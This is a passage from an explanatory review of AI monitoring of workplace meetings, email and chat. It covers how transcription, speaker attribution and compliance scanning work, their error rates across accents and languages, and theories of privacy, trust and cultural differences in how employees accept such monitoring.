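# Workplace monitoring of meetings, email and chat by AI: effects on employee trust, privacy and acceptance across cultures

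## How AI records and analyses meetings, email, chat and speech at work

AI monitoring of communication is the automatic capture and analysis of what employees say or write at work, for the employer's use. It covers meetings, calls, email, chat and, more recently, the questions employees type into an AI assistant. Employers kept email and recorded some telephone calls long before this, but a recording was of little use until someone listened to it. Software can now transcribe an hour of talk, summarise it in half a page, find a remark in it months later and measure how long each person spoke.

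People often record meetings with AI only so that nobody has to take notes. Banks and brokers supervise staff messages because regulators require it. Security teams look for leaked documents, personnel departments look for harassment, and managers may use the same material to rate performance. Some employers analyse existing messages and transcripts instead of surveying employees, for instance to learn how a department feels about a reorganisation. This practice is called passive listening. Vendors can also use recordings to train their AI models. A single transcript can serve all these purposes. When an employer gathers data for one purpose and then uses it for another, critics call this function creep.

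It also matters whether the employer holds content, meaning the words themselves, or metadata, meaning who wrote to whom, when, for how long and from which program. An employer can report either kind for a whole team or for a named person. Team figures can still reveal an individual's habits. In a team of three, a manager who knows two people's habits can work out the third's from the average.

Employee acceptance means willingness to work under monitoring on stated conditions, which differs from tolerating it. Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can speak up without punishment or humiliation. A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because somebody may record or judge it.

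### A meeting, from microphone to score

AI notetakers are software that transcribes and summarises meetings. According to the law firm MoFo, they typically join the call as a participant or connect to the meeting platform through a programming interface. A bot that joins appears in the attendee list. Transcription built into the platform, as in Microsoft Teams and Zoom, doesn't add an attendee but can show everyone a banner. A recorder on one person's computer can capture sound from its microphone and loudspeaker without having to give either signal, so the other people in the meeting may not know that it is running. Even when the tool is visible, the form and timing of the notice vary, and on some systems only the host or the subscriber controls the settings. Plaintiffs suing the notetaker company Otter.ai allege that it gave other participants no notice and trained its models on their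 speech.

Speech recognition software turns speech into text. Engineers measure its accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words people spoke. A rate of 10% means about one mistake for every ten words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software inserts enough extra words.

A transcript without names is of limited use, so the next step is speaker attribution (engineers call it diarisation), which assigns each stretch of the recording to a speaker. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, treats recognising the words and working out who spoke them as separate problems that meeting transcription software has to solve together. Attribution is easy for the three people at home because each has a separate audio stream. For the four at the table, the software must find the stretches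 of speech in one recording, compute a numerical profile of the voice in each, and group the stretches with similar profiles. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes this modular design and newer ones in which a single neural network performs most of these steps, but both kinds of design separate the voices without naming the speakers.

To identify speakers by name, the system needs voiceprints, which are numerical profiles of people's voices. According to Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment*, Teams builds the profile after an employee opts in, using what they say in meetings, usually over a couple of them. The administrator setting that permits this is on by default. Employees can delete their profile at any time, Microsoft deletes it after a year without use, and administrators cannot export it. Microsoft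 also states that it does not train models on the profiles. People without a profile appear in the transcript as "Speaker X", according to Microsoft's *Enable People Recognition on Teams Rooms*. In a room without speaker recognition, the AI notes credit the speech to the room, according to Microsoft's guide to Teams loudspeakers. Declining a voiceprint therefore gives employees some anonymity, though colleagues who were present can usually tell from the remarks who Speaker X was.

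A large language model then summarises the transcript. Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025), in *AutoMeet*, built the main parts of such a system and tried them with automotive engineers. They ran Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech recogniser, on local machines to protect the data. They then passed the transcript to the language model GPT-4o with an instruction to leave out names and other personal details. The model processed long transcripts in pieces, revising its summary with each new piece. The team checked more than 20 summaries by hand and found no personal data.

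The last stage of their design is storage and search. A person corrects each summary before it goes into a database with the list of participants, the project and the people who may see it. A chatbot then retrieves the summaries relevant to a question, adds them to the language model's prompt and displays the sources beside the answer. An engineer who missed the design review could ask what the group decided about the housing, and a manager could ask who had objected if the summaries included names. In the trial, the summaries left out names, and each engineer kept the files in a folder on their own computer instead of in a database.

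Some products also score the meeting. The simplest score is talk time, which the software calculates by adding up the speech it has assigned to each voice. For a sentiment score, a model rates wording or tone as positive or negative. An "engagement" score combines several such signals, perhaps share of talk, chat replies and whether the camera was on, using a formula the vendor chooses. Once the transcript has names and times, each score takes only a small extra calculation and no second recording, but errors from every earlier step carry over into it.

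### An email or chat message, from rule to reviewer

Written messages don't need to be transcribed because they are already text. Microsoft's documentation for Communication Compliance, part of its Purview range of compliance products, describes a typical process for checking them. An administrator writes a policy that sets whose messages to check and what to look for. The policy can look for keywords or patterns, such as card numbers, or use a classifier, which is a model trained on examples to recognise a category like threats, harassment or discrimination. It can cover email, private Teams chats, messages from outside services such as Instant Bloomberg, text inside images, and whatever employees type into Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. A preview version also covers meeting transcripts, which can end up in the same queue as emails.

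Microsoft's communication compliance system scans messages hourly and raises an alert once enough of them match a policy. According to *Create communication compliance policies*, the administrator sets this threshold and the share of matching messages that reviewers receive. A reviewer sees the message with the matching terms highlighted, the conversation around it and the history of earlier alerts about the same sender. Usernames appear as pseudonyms by default, but in a small department the text can still reveal who wrote it. The reviewer can close the alert, warn the sender, remove a Teams message, pass the case to legal investigators, or report the match to Microsoft as a mistake. Microsoft's stated reasons for using the product include the supervisory duties of American brokers and the possibility that stress at work can precede sabotage or leaks. Customers can also link their message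 policies to a second product that looks for risky insiders.

Keyword rules and classifiers are older than language models, and both are rigid. A rule that searches for "kill" also flags harmless phrases such as "I could kill for a coffee". A classifier handles such phrases better, but people must collect and label examples for every new category. A language model needs only a plain-language instruction, such as to flag messages whose writer seems likely to resign, and it can give a reason for each label. The same model can process emails, chat threads and rambling transcripts. In Microsoft's product, Copilot already summarises long conversations for the reviewer.

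A person who spent ten seconds on each of a million messages would need about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. AI saves much of that time. Before AI, employers left most workplace talk unexamined because reviewing it took too long, even when their rules allowed it.

However, checking everything can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages would flag 900 violations and 9,990 messages that broke no rule.

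- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alerts: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of alerts that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

The classifier flags about 11 harmless messages for every real violation because violations are rare, and it misses 100 violations. If 10,000 of the messages broke the rule instead of 1,000, about 48% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. Microsoft's settings allow only a tenth of the matches to be sent to reviewers. This reduces their work but not the proportion of false alerts, since they would see 90 true alerts and 999 false ones.

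A second check by a language model can help a good deal. If it passed on 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones, reviewers would get 810 true and about 500 false alerts, so 62% would be right. That holds only if the language model does not make the same mistakes as the classifier, and both may well flag a sarcastic joke. Microsoft acknowledges that wrongly matched messages will "occasionally" reach reviewers. For rare offences, this may happen more often than that word suggests, and an alert by itself is weak evidence against anybody.

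### What an administrator can see

The administrator of an ordinary office suite can see a good deal about employees' activity without buying separate surveillance software. *WFH*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in June 2022, examined Microsoft's Office 365. The suite's general productivity reports gave figures for the whole organisation, but the Teams admin centre, a few clicks away in the same product, let an administrator select one employee and see their time spent on calls, number of messages, and number of group and one-to-one meetings. Those screens may have changed since.

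Copilot keeps a more detailed record. According to Microsoft, its audit log records who used the assistant, when, in which program, and which files it drew on for each answer. The log entry contains identifying numbers instead of the text of the prompt and reply. Although this is metadata, the file names are readable, so an entry linking an employee to a document called "grievance draft" late on a Sunday would strongly suggest what the employee was doing. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days by default.

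Administrators with a special viewer role can read the text of employees' Copilot prompts and replies, according to Microsoft's guide to Copilot and Purview. The service also copies both into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Neither the employee nor the administrator is meant to open that folder directly, but compliance staff can search it with the tools that lawyers use to collect evidence. According to Microsoft's retention guide, if the employer keeps such messages for 30 days and an employee deletes a prompt on day 10, the prompt disappears from the employee's screen but remains searchable until the 30 days are over and a clean-up job has run, which typically takes up to another week. Even if the policy is to delete messages after one day, a message can stay searchable for 16 days. A legal hold prevents deletion for as long as it lasts.

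The existence of these records does not show that anyone reads them. Illingworth (2026), who criticises such record-keeping in the blog post *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, knew of no employer shown to have disciplined an employee for the content of prompts in a company AI tool. To judge the risk, employees would need to know who holds the viewer role and how long records are kept, both of which their employer decides.

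### How often the transcripts and summaries are wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on the recording. In the automotive trial, Baeuerle and colleagues measured a word error rate of 23% for a single speaker giving a presentation in good sound, and 65% for a presentation mixed with group discussion. Whisper also got technical terms wrong, writing "centering" for "sintering". Speech recognisers do far better on the read-aloud sentences that many standard tests use. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a test with spontaneous speech from YouTube, which is much closer to meeting speech, though not the same. Google's Chirp 3 got 4% of the words wrong in read Malay and 29% in spontaneous Malay. For Japanese, where errors are counted by character, the figures were 4% and 36%.

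Tu and colleagues also tested six English accents. The table gives the word error rates, in per cent, for five widely known systems.

| System | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Scottish | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 17.4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 16.8 | 8.1 | 18.7 | 12.0 | 31.3 | 16.6 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 14.0 |
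| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 66.1 | 17.1 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 43.6 | 35.9 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 13.0 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 24.3 | 12.5 |

Error rates depend as much on the supplier as on the accent. Azure got one word in three wrong for Indian speakers, and Chirp 3 got one in twelve wrong. Every system in the table had its highest or second-highest error rate with Scottish speakers, most of whom have English as their first language. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose systems did well. Error rates vary even more between languages and dialects. The best system got 10% of the words wrong in Vietnamese and 51% in Moroccan Arabic. Among Chinese dialects, the best character error rate was 6% for Cantonese and its relatives and 43% for Gan.

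That test had no American or standard British speakers, so it cannot show how much worse recognisers do on other accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Connecting the Dots*. They ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and in each set compared a standard accent with the accent that fared worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between standard southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese English. The gap narrowed reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets. From one system to the next, the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points.

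That last figure needs some care, because several of the 16 systems had aims other than the best possible English transcript, such as covering a thousand languages, and an employer need not buy the newest one. But Metzger and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Of 61 evaluations that developers reported for these systems, only 12 considered accent at all, so a developer can easily make a system worse for minority speakers without noticing. The problem is also old. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) cites a 2020 audit in which commercial recognisers made twice as many errors on African American Vernacular English as on standard American English.

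The usual measure of speaker attribution is the diarisation error rate, which is the amount of time that the software misses, invents or credits to the wrong person, as a share of all speech. Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested five systems on 197 hours of meetings, telephone calls and broadcasts. The best, a commercial service called PyannoteAI, had an average error rate of 11.2%, or between five and six minutes if the design review contained 50 minutes of speech. Much of this error comes in segments of about a third of a second where people start or stop speaking, which hardly matter for notes. PyannoteAI's error rate was 6.6% in English, 8.3% in German, 10.0% in Mandarin, 13.8% in Japanese and 14.3% in Spanish.

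Diarisation, or working out who spoke when, is harder in Indian languages. Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues (2026), in *Indic DiarBench*, recorded and collected 108 hours of conversation in India's 22 official languages. Sarvam, which employs several of the researchers, had the lowest error rate at 16.0%, compared with 23.5% for Amazon's service, 34.8% for Microsoft's and 74.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scoring was stricter than that of Lanzendörfer and colleagues, who ignored errors within a quarter of a second of a speaker change, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. *Anuvani-Diarization* (2026), a later test on the same recordings, reports 16.8% for its own system, which suggests that about 16% is the current limit on these recordings.

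In the Indian results, errors rose as overlapping speech increased, so a lively argument is recorded less accurately than a series of monologues. Gemini also missed many short utterances, such as words of agreement and interjections. A talk-time or engagement score based on such output would omit these signs that people are following, and could rank a quiet but attentive colleague below one who gave a single long speech.

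Language models repair some of this damage. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, points out that a model can produce a useful summary from a transcript with wrong words and names. But language models also introduce errors. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, all at Microsoft, used software to ask three OpenAI models questions about 20 meeting transcripts. The models acted as meeting assistants, and another language model graded each answer for accuracy and completeness. The share of poor answers was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for the small GPT-4.1-mini.

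The testing software learned which kinds of question caused errors and asked more of them, which raised these rates above what an employee would get from an ordinary mix of questions. In a comparison on five of the transcripts, the rate fell from 7.1% to 2.9% when the software picked the kinds of question at random. However, the graders assumed each transcript was correct, so any mishearing would add to the errors. The strongest model did much better than the weakest, so these figures will date quickly.

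The kinds of error will probably remain relevant longer than the error rates. The most common was overconfident paraphrase, which turns a tentative remark into a firm one. The next most common were numbers and quantities that the transcript didn't support, followed by remarks credited to the wrong speaker. The strongest model's characteristic error was making up action items. A colleague who reads only the summary of the design review cannot spot any of these errors, and the person who supposedly promised the drawings by Friday may not find out until after the deadline.

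The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 British local authorities who had used AI transcription, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). The social workers said the tools saved time. According to the charity CARE (2026), the research also found false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records, though interviews cannot show how common such errors are. Writing for the institute, Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, provided someone reviews the output properly.

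Emotion inference, the estimation of a person's feelings from voice, face, text or behaviour, has weaker scientific support than the methods above. Nobody can check an emotion label against the feeling itself, as an engineer can check a transcript against the recording. Developers commonly train their systems on actors performing emotions, or on annotators' guesses about faces or audio clips. A system may match the annotators' labels nine times in ten and still be wrong about what the speaker felt. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on faces in 2019 and concluded that facial movements do not reliably reveal emotion. People scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, they scowl for other reasons such as concentration, and expression varies with culture and situation.

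Voice and wording carry some information about mood. Averaging over a large department cancels random errors, so a trend across hundreds of people's messages is more reliable than a label on one person's remark. Averaging does not cancel errors that skew results in the same direction for a whole group. If speech recognition software gets a quarter of Scottish speakers' words wrong, a model that rates the sentiment of the transcripts has less accurate text for all of them. The European Union has banned most emotion inference at work, partly because of doubts about its reliability.

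## Why being monitored might change trust and behaviour, and why cultures might differ

Employees may behave differently because a transcript exists, however accurate it is. Suppose an engineer says in a design review that she may have got the housing's tolerances wrong. Her colleagues check the drawings, find a small mistake and fix it that afternoon. Eight months later her manager, who was not at the meeting, searches the transcripts for her name while writing her performance review and finds the remark. She knew an AI notetaker was running, but nobody had told her the notes could affect her rating.

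Most people would feel that something had gone wrong here. Theorists disagree about what went wrong, so they also disagree about how the engineer will behave at the next meeting and what her employer should change. Most of their theories predate AI notetakers and come from research on personnel files, websites and computer monitoring.

### Control over what one has said

*Recorded Work Meetings and Algorithmic Tools*, by Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, quotes the management researchers Dianna Stone and Eugene Stone-Romero, who define workplace privacy as the ability to control the release and spread of information about oneself, regulate one's dealings with others and shut out unwanted intrusions. In their view, this ability lets people act without being under others' control. If employees lose control of the information, they will probably start to behave with possible watchers in mind.

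In *Information Privacy in Organizations*, Alge, Ballinger and colleagues (2006) distinguish employees' control over information gathering (what the employer collects and stores) from their control over information handling (who uses and sees it). They add legitimacy, or whether the employer's practices meet employees' expectations of proper conduct. In their model, employees feel more empowered when they have more of both kinds of control and the practices are more legitimate, and empowered employees volunteer more ideas and help colleagues more.

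Alge and colleagues checked their measure on 310 university staff and then surveyed 303 working graduates, each paired with a colleague who rated the graduate's creativity and helpfulness. The answers fitted the model, and because colleagues did the rating, contented people answering every question positively cannot alone explain the result. But the survey cannot show that privacy came first, since employers may give more control to staff who are already creative and helpful.

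The engineer had some control over gathering, because she could see the notetaker and might have objected, but she had none over handling. Employees usually judge gathering when the employer announces it, and handling only later, when they see what the employer does with the data. A staff survey in the first month of using an AI notetaker could therefore find little concern, and trust could still fall at the first round of performance reviews.

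### Weighing the risk of speaking

According to the privacy calculus, an idea from 1977, people weigh what they expect to gain by disclosing something against what they might lose. Employees should therefore accept more monitoring when it is more useful to them or less risky. *Acceptance of Smart Electronic Monitoring at Work* describes an online experiment that tested this idea with 661 people by varying how much an emergency detection system would help in a rescue and how far its tracking invaded privacy.

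Employees can weigh the same things before every remark in a meeting. Suppose the engineer values helping her team at 10 points and would lose 200 points if her manager held the mistake against her. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected loss is 4 points and she speaks. If a searchable transcript raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss is 20 points and she keeps quiet, even if her manager is no harsher than before. Because the whole team gains from her honesty while she alone bears the risk, she may stay silent when the company would want her to speak.

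An employee who agrees to monitoring cannot know how likely it is to expand later. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objects that systems of notice and consent assume people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Some of those facts may not exist yet. For example, *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barclays introduced software in 2020 that gave its leaders anonymous figures on staff activity, and later extended it to track individuals.

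The calculus also works less well where one side has much more power. *Privacy at work* (Bhave, Teo and Dalal, 2020) applies it to employers as well as employees, because employees expect to control their personal information while employers expect extensive access to it. An engineer who cannot refuse an AI notetaker without annoying her manager may agree to it and still dislike it. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (Martin, 2019) disputes the common inference that people who hand over information do not value their privacy. Agreement at work is even weaker evidence that people do not value it, because few can change jobs as easily as they can leave a website.

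### Boundaries between colleagues

According to the communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory, people who confide in others make them co-owners of the information and expect them to follow rules, often unspoken, about who else may know it. When someone breaks these rules, causing what Petronio calls boundary turbulence, people respond by telling fewer others or saying less.

On this account, the breach causes the harm, not the recording. The harm can also spread to people who did nothing wrong. For example, the engineer may become guarded with her teammates because anything she tells them in a meeting can now reach her manager.

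Cardon and colleagues, who used Petronio's idea in interviews with American, Chinese and German professionals, give a reason to expect more turbulence over meetings than over email. People plan and filter what they write, but tend to disclose much more when they talk in person. An employer that starts transcribing meetings therefore gets more candid material than one that stores email.

### Whether the use fits the setting

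In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that both the gathering and the spread of information must fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but would be shocked if the results went to an employer. Researchers who use her theory of contextual integrity describe each flow of information by five features, and four of those features change when the engineer's remark moves from the meeting to her review.

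| Feature | Design review | Performance review |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The engineer | The engineer |
| Sender | The engineer | The transcript search |
| Recipient | Six colleagues | Her manager |
| Kind of information | A doubt about a part | Evidence of carelessness |
| Terms of sharing | To find faults early | To decide her rating |

Researchers can test the theory by changing who receives a text or what it is used for, while keeping the words the same. If Nissenbaum is right, the engineer will happily let a colleague who missed the meeting read the transcript, but will object when her manager uses it to rate her. The two cases should bother her equally if privacy depended only on how sensitive the words were.

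*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes contextual integrity as one of the dominant theories of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. The theory is harder to apply where norms are unsettled, as they are for AI notetakers. If enough employers consult transcripts for performance reviews, employees may come to expect it, but that expectation is a poor test of whether the practice is acceptable, because employers created it by repeating the practice.

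The business ethicist Kirsten Martin, in *Understanding Privacy Online* (2015), treats privacy norms as a social contract that the people in a particular relationship work out among themselves, often without stating it. As Cardon and colleagues summarise her work, she contrasts this with two other views, which treat privacy as a matter of access or of control. On the access view, the engineer gave up her privacy by speaking in front of six people. On the control view, she gave it up when she clicked past the recording notice. Under the social contract, her privacy depends on what the team and the company understood the notes to be for.

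A team that helped write the rules should therefore accept more recording than a team that received identical rules by email. Two teams in the same building, under the same law, might also settle on different norms. The weak point is unequal bargaining power, because the employer usually drafts the policy and can dismiss the employee. An unspoken agreement also leaves an employee with no proof if her manager remembers it differently.

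### Fairness, freedom and distrust

The engineer might accept a poor rating if she thought her manager had reached it fairly. Research on procedural justice concerns how people judge the way a decision is made, including whether the evidence was accurate and whether they could respond to it. Alge and colleagues, citing the organisational scholar Robert Bies, say this kind of fairness overlaps heavily with privacy.

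Accuracy may affect how invasive and how fair monitoring seems. Stone-Romero, Stone and Hyatt (2003), in *Personnel Selection Procedures And Invasion Of Privacy*, surveyed 149 adults, most of them employed, about methods of choosing job applicants. People found a method more invasive the more it could wrongly discredit an applicant. If the same is true of transcripts, employees whose accents the software handles worst have reason to feel most invaded. An employer could cheaply test whether fairness affects acceptance by letting half its staff read and correct their transcripts before a review. If it does, those staff should accept the process more readily even if their ratings come out the same.

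Loss of autonomy can do harm even when the record is perfect and the procedure fair. People tend to put more thought and effort into work that they feel they direct themselves. If monitoring makes them feel controlled, they may do what the system measures and little else. Reactance theory predicts that people who feel they are losing a freedom will try to get it back. *Electronic performance monitoring* (2024) applies this theory to keyboard and camera monitoring in the United States. In the design team, the engineers might discuss their doubts by phone before the meeting, so anyone reading the transcript would think they had none.

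Being watched also affects performance directly. Psychologists have long argued that it helps people with easy, practised tasks and hinders them with difficult ones. If so, recording may do little harm to a routine status update but more to a discussion of why a part keeps breaking.

Whether monitoring feels controlling depends partly on what employees think it is for. *Big Brother or big bother?*, a study of electronic monitoring of salespeople, found that those who believed managers monitored to inform them paid more attention to customers' needs, while those who saw monitoring as a means of control paid less. Both effects were weaker in highly bureaucratic organisations, perhaps because staff there expect record-keeping and read less into it. Feedback on talk time should therefore do less harm when only the employee can see it than when her manager sees it. Later experiments with algorithmic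 monitoring have examined this difference.

Monitoring and distrust can also reinforce each other. Gelman and colleagues note that employees often see monitoring as a sign that their employer does not trust them. Those who do may stop doing favours and volunteering for extra work. The manager then sees less initiative and adds more monitoring, which seems to confirm the employees' suspicion. This cycle could start with either the manager or the employees, so a survey that finds more distrust in closely monitored workplaces does not show whether the monitoring or the distrust came first.

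The reason for the monitoring should matter a good deal. Staff have little reason to feel suspected when a bank records calls because its regulator requires it, but more when a manager turns on transcription the day after a quarrel. Managers may not notice the difference. According to Bernstein's review *Making Transparency Transparent*, they consider observation almost entirely from the observer's side.

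### The case for keeping a record

All these theories compare a recorded meeting with a private one, but the engineer's manager would have written a review either way, and without transcripts would have relied on memory. Managers remember last month better than last winter, and may recall the successes of people they like and the mistakes of people they don't. A transcript from January is as complete as one from November. In this case, it would also show that the engineer herself raised the fault before the company had made any housings. Without it, her manager might credit the colleague who announced the repair.

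A record of what employees said can clear them of an accusation as well as support one. If a colleague claims that an engineer promised drawings by Friday or insulted a supplier, the engineer can point to the record. Junior employees have the most to gain, because people tend to believe the senior person when there is no evidence. Gelman and colleagues also list protection against harassment as one purpose of email monitoring. A manager who interrupts or belittles people may stop once there is a transcript, and this kind of restraint is welcome.

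Quiet contributors could benefit too. Many people have had a suggestion ignored in a meeting, only for a louder colleague to get the credit for it later. If the notes attributed speech accurately, they would show who made the suggestion first. Some employees find such arguments convincing. In Kolarik's (2025) *Investigating Cultural Differences in Employee Privacy Perceptions*, among respondents who preferred compulsory monitoring, British ones said that it measured work fairly, and French ones said that it would help them get paid for overtime.

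If this case is right, support for recording should be strongest among people whom managers have overlooked or falsely accused. Under the distrust account, these people should be less supportive, because employees who distrust their managers should be the most suspicious of giving them a new tool. Both could be true if employees distrust their own manager but trust whoever keeps the record, such as an independent personnel department.

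The benefits depend heavily on who can search the transcript. It protects the engineer only if she can search it herself and show the whole exchange. If only her manager can search it, he can quote her admission and leave out the repair, so his account could be as biased as one from memory. Quiet contributors would also lose some of the credit because of transcription errors. Even a perfect transcript covers only what people say in meetings, so an engineer who solves problems alone at her desk could look idle.

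### Predictions about culture

Most research on cultural differences at work uses the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, who began by surveying IBM employees in more than 50 countries. Three matter most here. Individualism is how far people mainly look after themselves and their immediate families, rather than owing loyalty to a larger group as they do in a collectivist society. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of a society accept and expect inequality. Uncertainty avoidance is how uneasy people are with ambiguous situations, and so how much they prefer clear rules. Each country has a score on each dimension, usually between 0 and 100. In the figures Kolarik uses, the United Kingdom scores 89 for individualism and 35 for power distance, France scores 71 and 68, and Japan scores 46 and 54.

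Panina and Aiello (2005), in *Acceptance of electronic monitoring and its consequences in different cultural contexts*, brought these dimensions into research on monitoring. They were writing about multinational companies that were moving technical jobs to developing countries and wanted to check quality from a distance. In their model, the features of a monitoring system interact with national culture to determine whether employees find it acceptable and fair, which then affects outcomes for employees and the organisation. The same feature can therefore have different effects in different places, so a company might need a different design for each country. The model is conceptual, so other researchers would have to test it.

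Researchers usually expect employees in individualistic countries to object more to monitoring, because people there value independence. They expect employees to reject monitoring as a sign of distrust in countries with low power distance, and to accept it as a manager's right in countries where power distance is high. They also expect managers to monitor more in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, since information reduces uncertainty.

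The prediction about power distance is less convincing when people have to speak. Kolarik cites research by Viberg and colleagues on software that tracks students' learning, which found that perceived privacy risk and reluctance to disclose information both rose with power distance. Where power distance is high, people may question authority less but also trust it less. In *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings*, an article for association managers, Harrison and Macchiarella (2026) expect junior staff in India, China and Malaysia to speak less in recorded meetings because their words become permanent and attributable. They write that people in the Netherlands, Australia and Denmark often see recording as a way to hold everyone equally accountable. They cite no studies for these contrasts, and their view of low power distance contradicts the usual prediction.

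Deference to authority could explain both why employees accept monitoring and why they stay silent under it. An engineer in a strongly hierarchical office might consent to being recorded, then never mention a problem with a part's tolerances in a recorded meeting. An employer that looked only at the consent forms would think the tool was a success. Researchers therefore need to measure stated acceptance of monitoring separately from how openly people speak while they are monitored.

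Uncertainty avoidance could also either raise or lower acceptance of monitoring. People who dislike ambiguity may welcome an exact record of who agreed to what, or may worry about how it could be used later. Cardon and colleagues cite a study of Germany, the United States and China that linked greater uncertainty avoidance to greater concern about privacy. Acceptance may depend on the rules for keeping and using the record. Employees in countries with high uncertainty avoidance might readily accept a transcript that the company must delete after 30 days and cannot use in performance reviews, but strongly resist one with no stated limits.

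Kolarik reviews earlier work on individualism and privacy and finds contradictory results. In some research on social media, people in individualistic countries worried less about privacy, partly because they thought harm was more likely to happen to others. Other researchers found no link. Cockcroft and Rekker, whom Kolarik also cites, suggest that the effect depends on who receives the data, since people in collectivist countries want more privacy on social media but are more accepting of collection by governments and employers. That would fit contextual integrity at least as well as the idea that cultures differ in a general preference for privacy.

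In a small test of his own, Kolarik asked 61 employees in Britain, France and Japan to choose between two hypothetical job offers that differed only in whether monitoring was optional or compulsory. His figures imply that 13 of the 21 Japanese respondents chose compulsory monitoring, compared with 11 of the 40 British and French ones. Individualism predicted the choice, but power distance did not. The Japanese respondents who chose compulsory monitoring mentioned shared benefits, collaboration and the company's openness about what it did, and obeying managers was not their main theme. One insisted that "our data must be used correctly to benefit everyone!"

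This is suggestive, but the statistics cannot show that individualism was the cause. Everyone in a country had the same two national scores, and with only three countries, a model with two such scores and a constant can reproduce each country's result exactly, whatever the real explanation. Anything else that sets Japan apart from Britain and France, such as its employment law, could explain the difference equally well. Kolarik also recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and describes the comparison as exploratory.

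### What national averages leave out

Even a well-established difference between countries might not apply to the individuals in them. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that it does the ecological fallacy. For example, if 80 of 100 employees in one country are deferential and 20 of 100 are in another, assuming that every employee is like the majority in their country would be wrong for 20 people in each.

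| | Deferential employees who accept monitoring | Other employees who accept it | All who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 44 of 80 (55%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 60 of 100 |
| Second country | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 40 of 100 |

The more deferential country accepts more monitoring, but within each country, more deferential employees accept less. A manager who saw only the country-level figures would wrongly conclude that deferential employees are more accepting of monitoring. Hofstede derived his dimensions from country averages and did not intend them to describe individual personalities.

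The scores have other weaknesses. The first ones came from a single company in the 1960s and 1970s. Later researchers have surveyed other groups, but scores can become outdated as societies change. Critics also argue that measures of power distance mix up a society's values with the way its bosses supervise. If so, a high score may partly reflect strict management, and using it to explain why employees put up with strict management would be circular.

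*Empowering employees* compares an oil and gas organisation in the United States with one in Qatar, and finds that both national and corporate culture affected how employees saw monitoring. With only one organisation in each country, it is hard to separate the two effects. Differences in law and experience could also look like cultural differences. In Cardon and colleagues' interviews, the Americans had the most experience of recorded meetings, and nearly all the Germans brought up European data protection law.

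A better test would keep the employer, the software and the rules the same in several countries. A multinational could transcribe the design reviews of randomly chosen teams in Rotterdam and Kuala Lumpur, ask everyone whether they accept it, and have outside researchers ask them anonymously which doubts they had kept to themselves. If transcription made the Malaysian engineers hold back more than the Dutch ones, even though more of the Malaysians said they accepted it, deference would be a good explanation. If the difference disappeared among engineers equally used to recording, experience with recording would be a better explanation.

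## Experiments on algorithmic monitoring and AI in meetings

Surveys alone cannot show whether monitoring causes distrust or follows from it. Experiments can separate the two by randomly assigning people to different working conditions. If the groups then behave differently, the conditions are the likely cause.

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four studies with 1,195 people in the United States to test whether people react worse to monitoring by AI than by a person. They expected people to feel less free under AI, because people tend to think that software ignores context and to overestimate how well a human observer can read their intentions. Every participant faced or imagined an observer, so the studies cannot show how AI monitoring compares with no monitoring.

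### AI and human observers

Schlund and Zitek first asked 107 people, recruited online, to describe one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and another when a person had. Participants then rated how much autonomy they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.81 for AI and 3.32 for a person. Their wish to resist, for instance by criticising the monitoring, gaming it or finding an organisation without it, averaged 3.54 for AI and 2.93 for a person.

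Both differences had an effect size (d) of about 0.3, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. However, only the order of the two memories was random, so the occasions may have differed in other ways. For example, someone might have compared exam software that accused them of cheating with a supervisor they liked.

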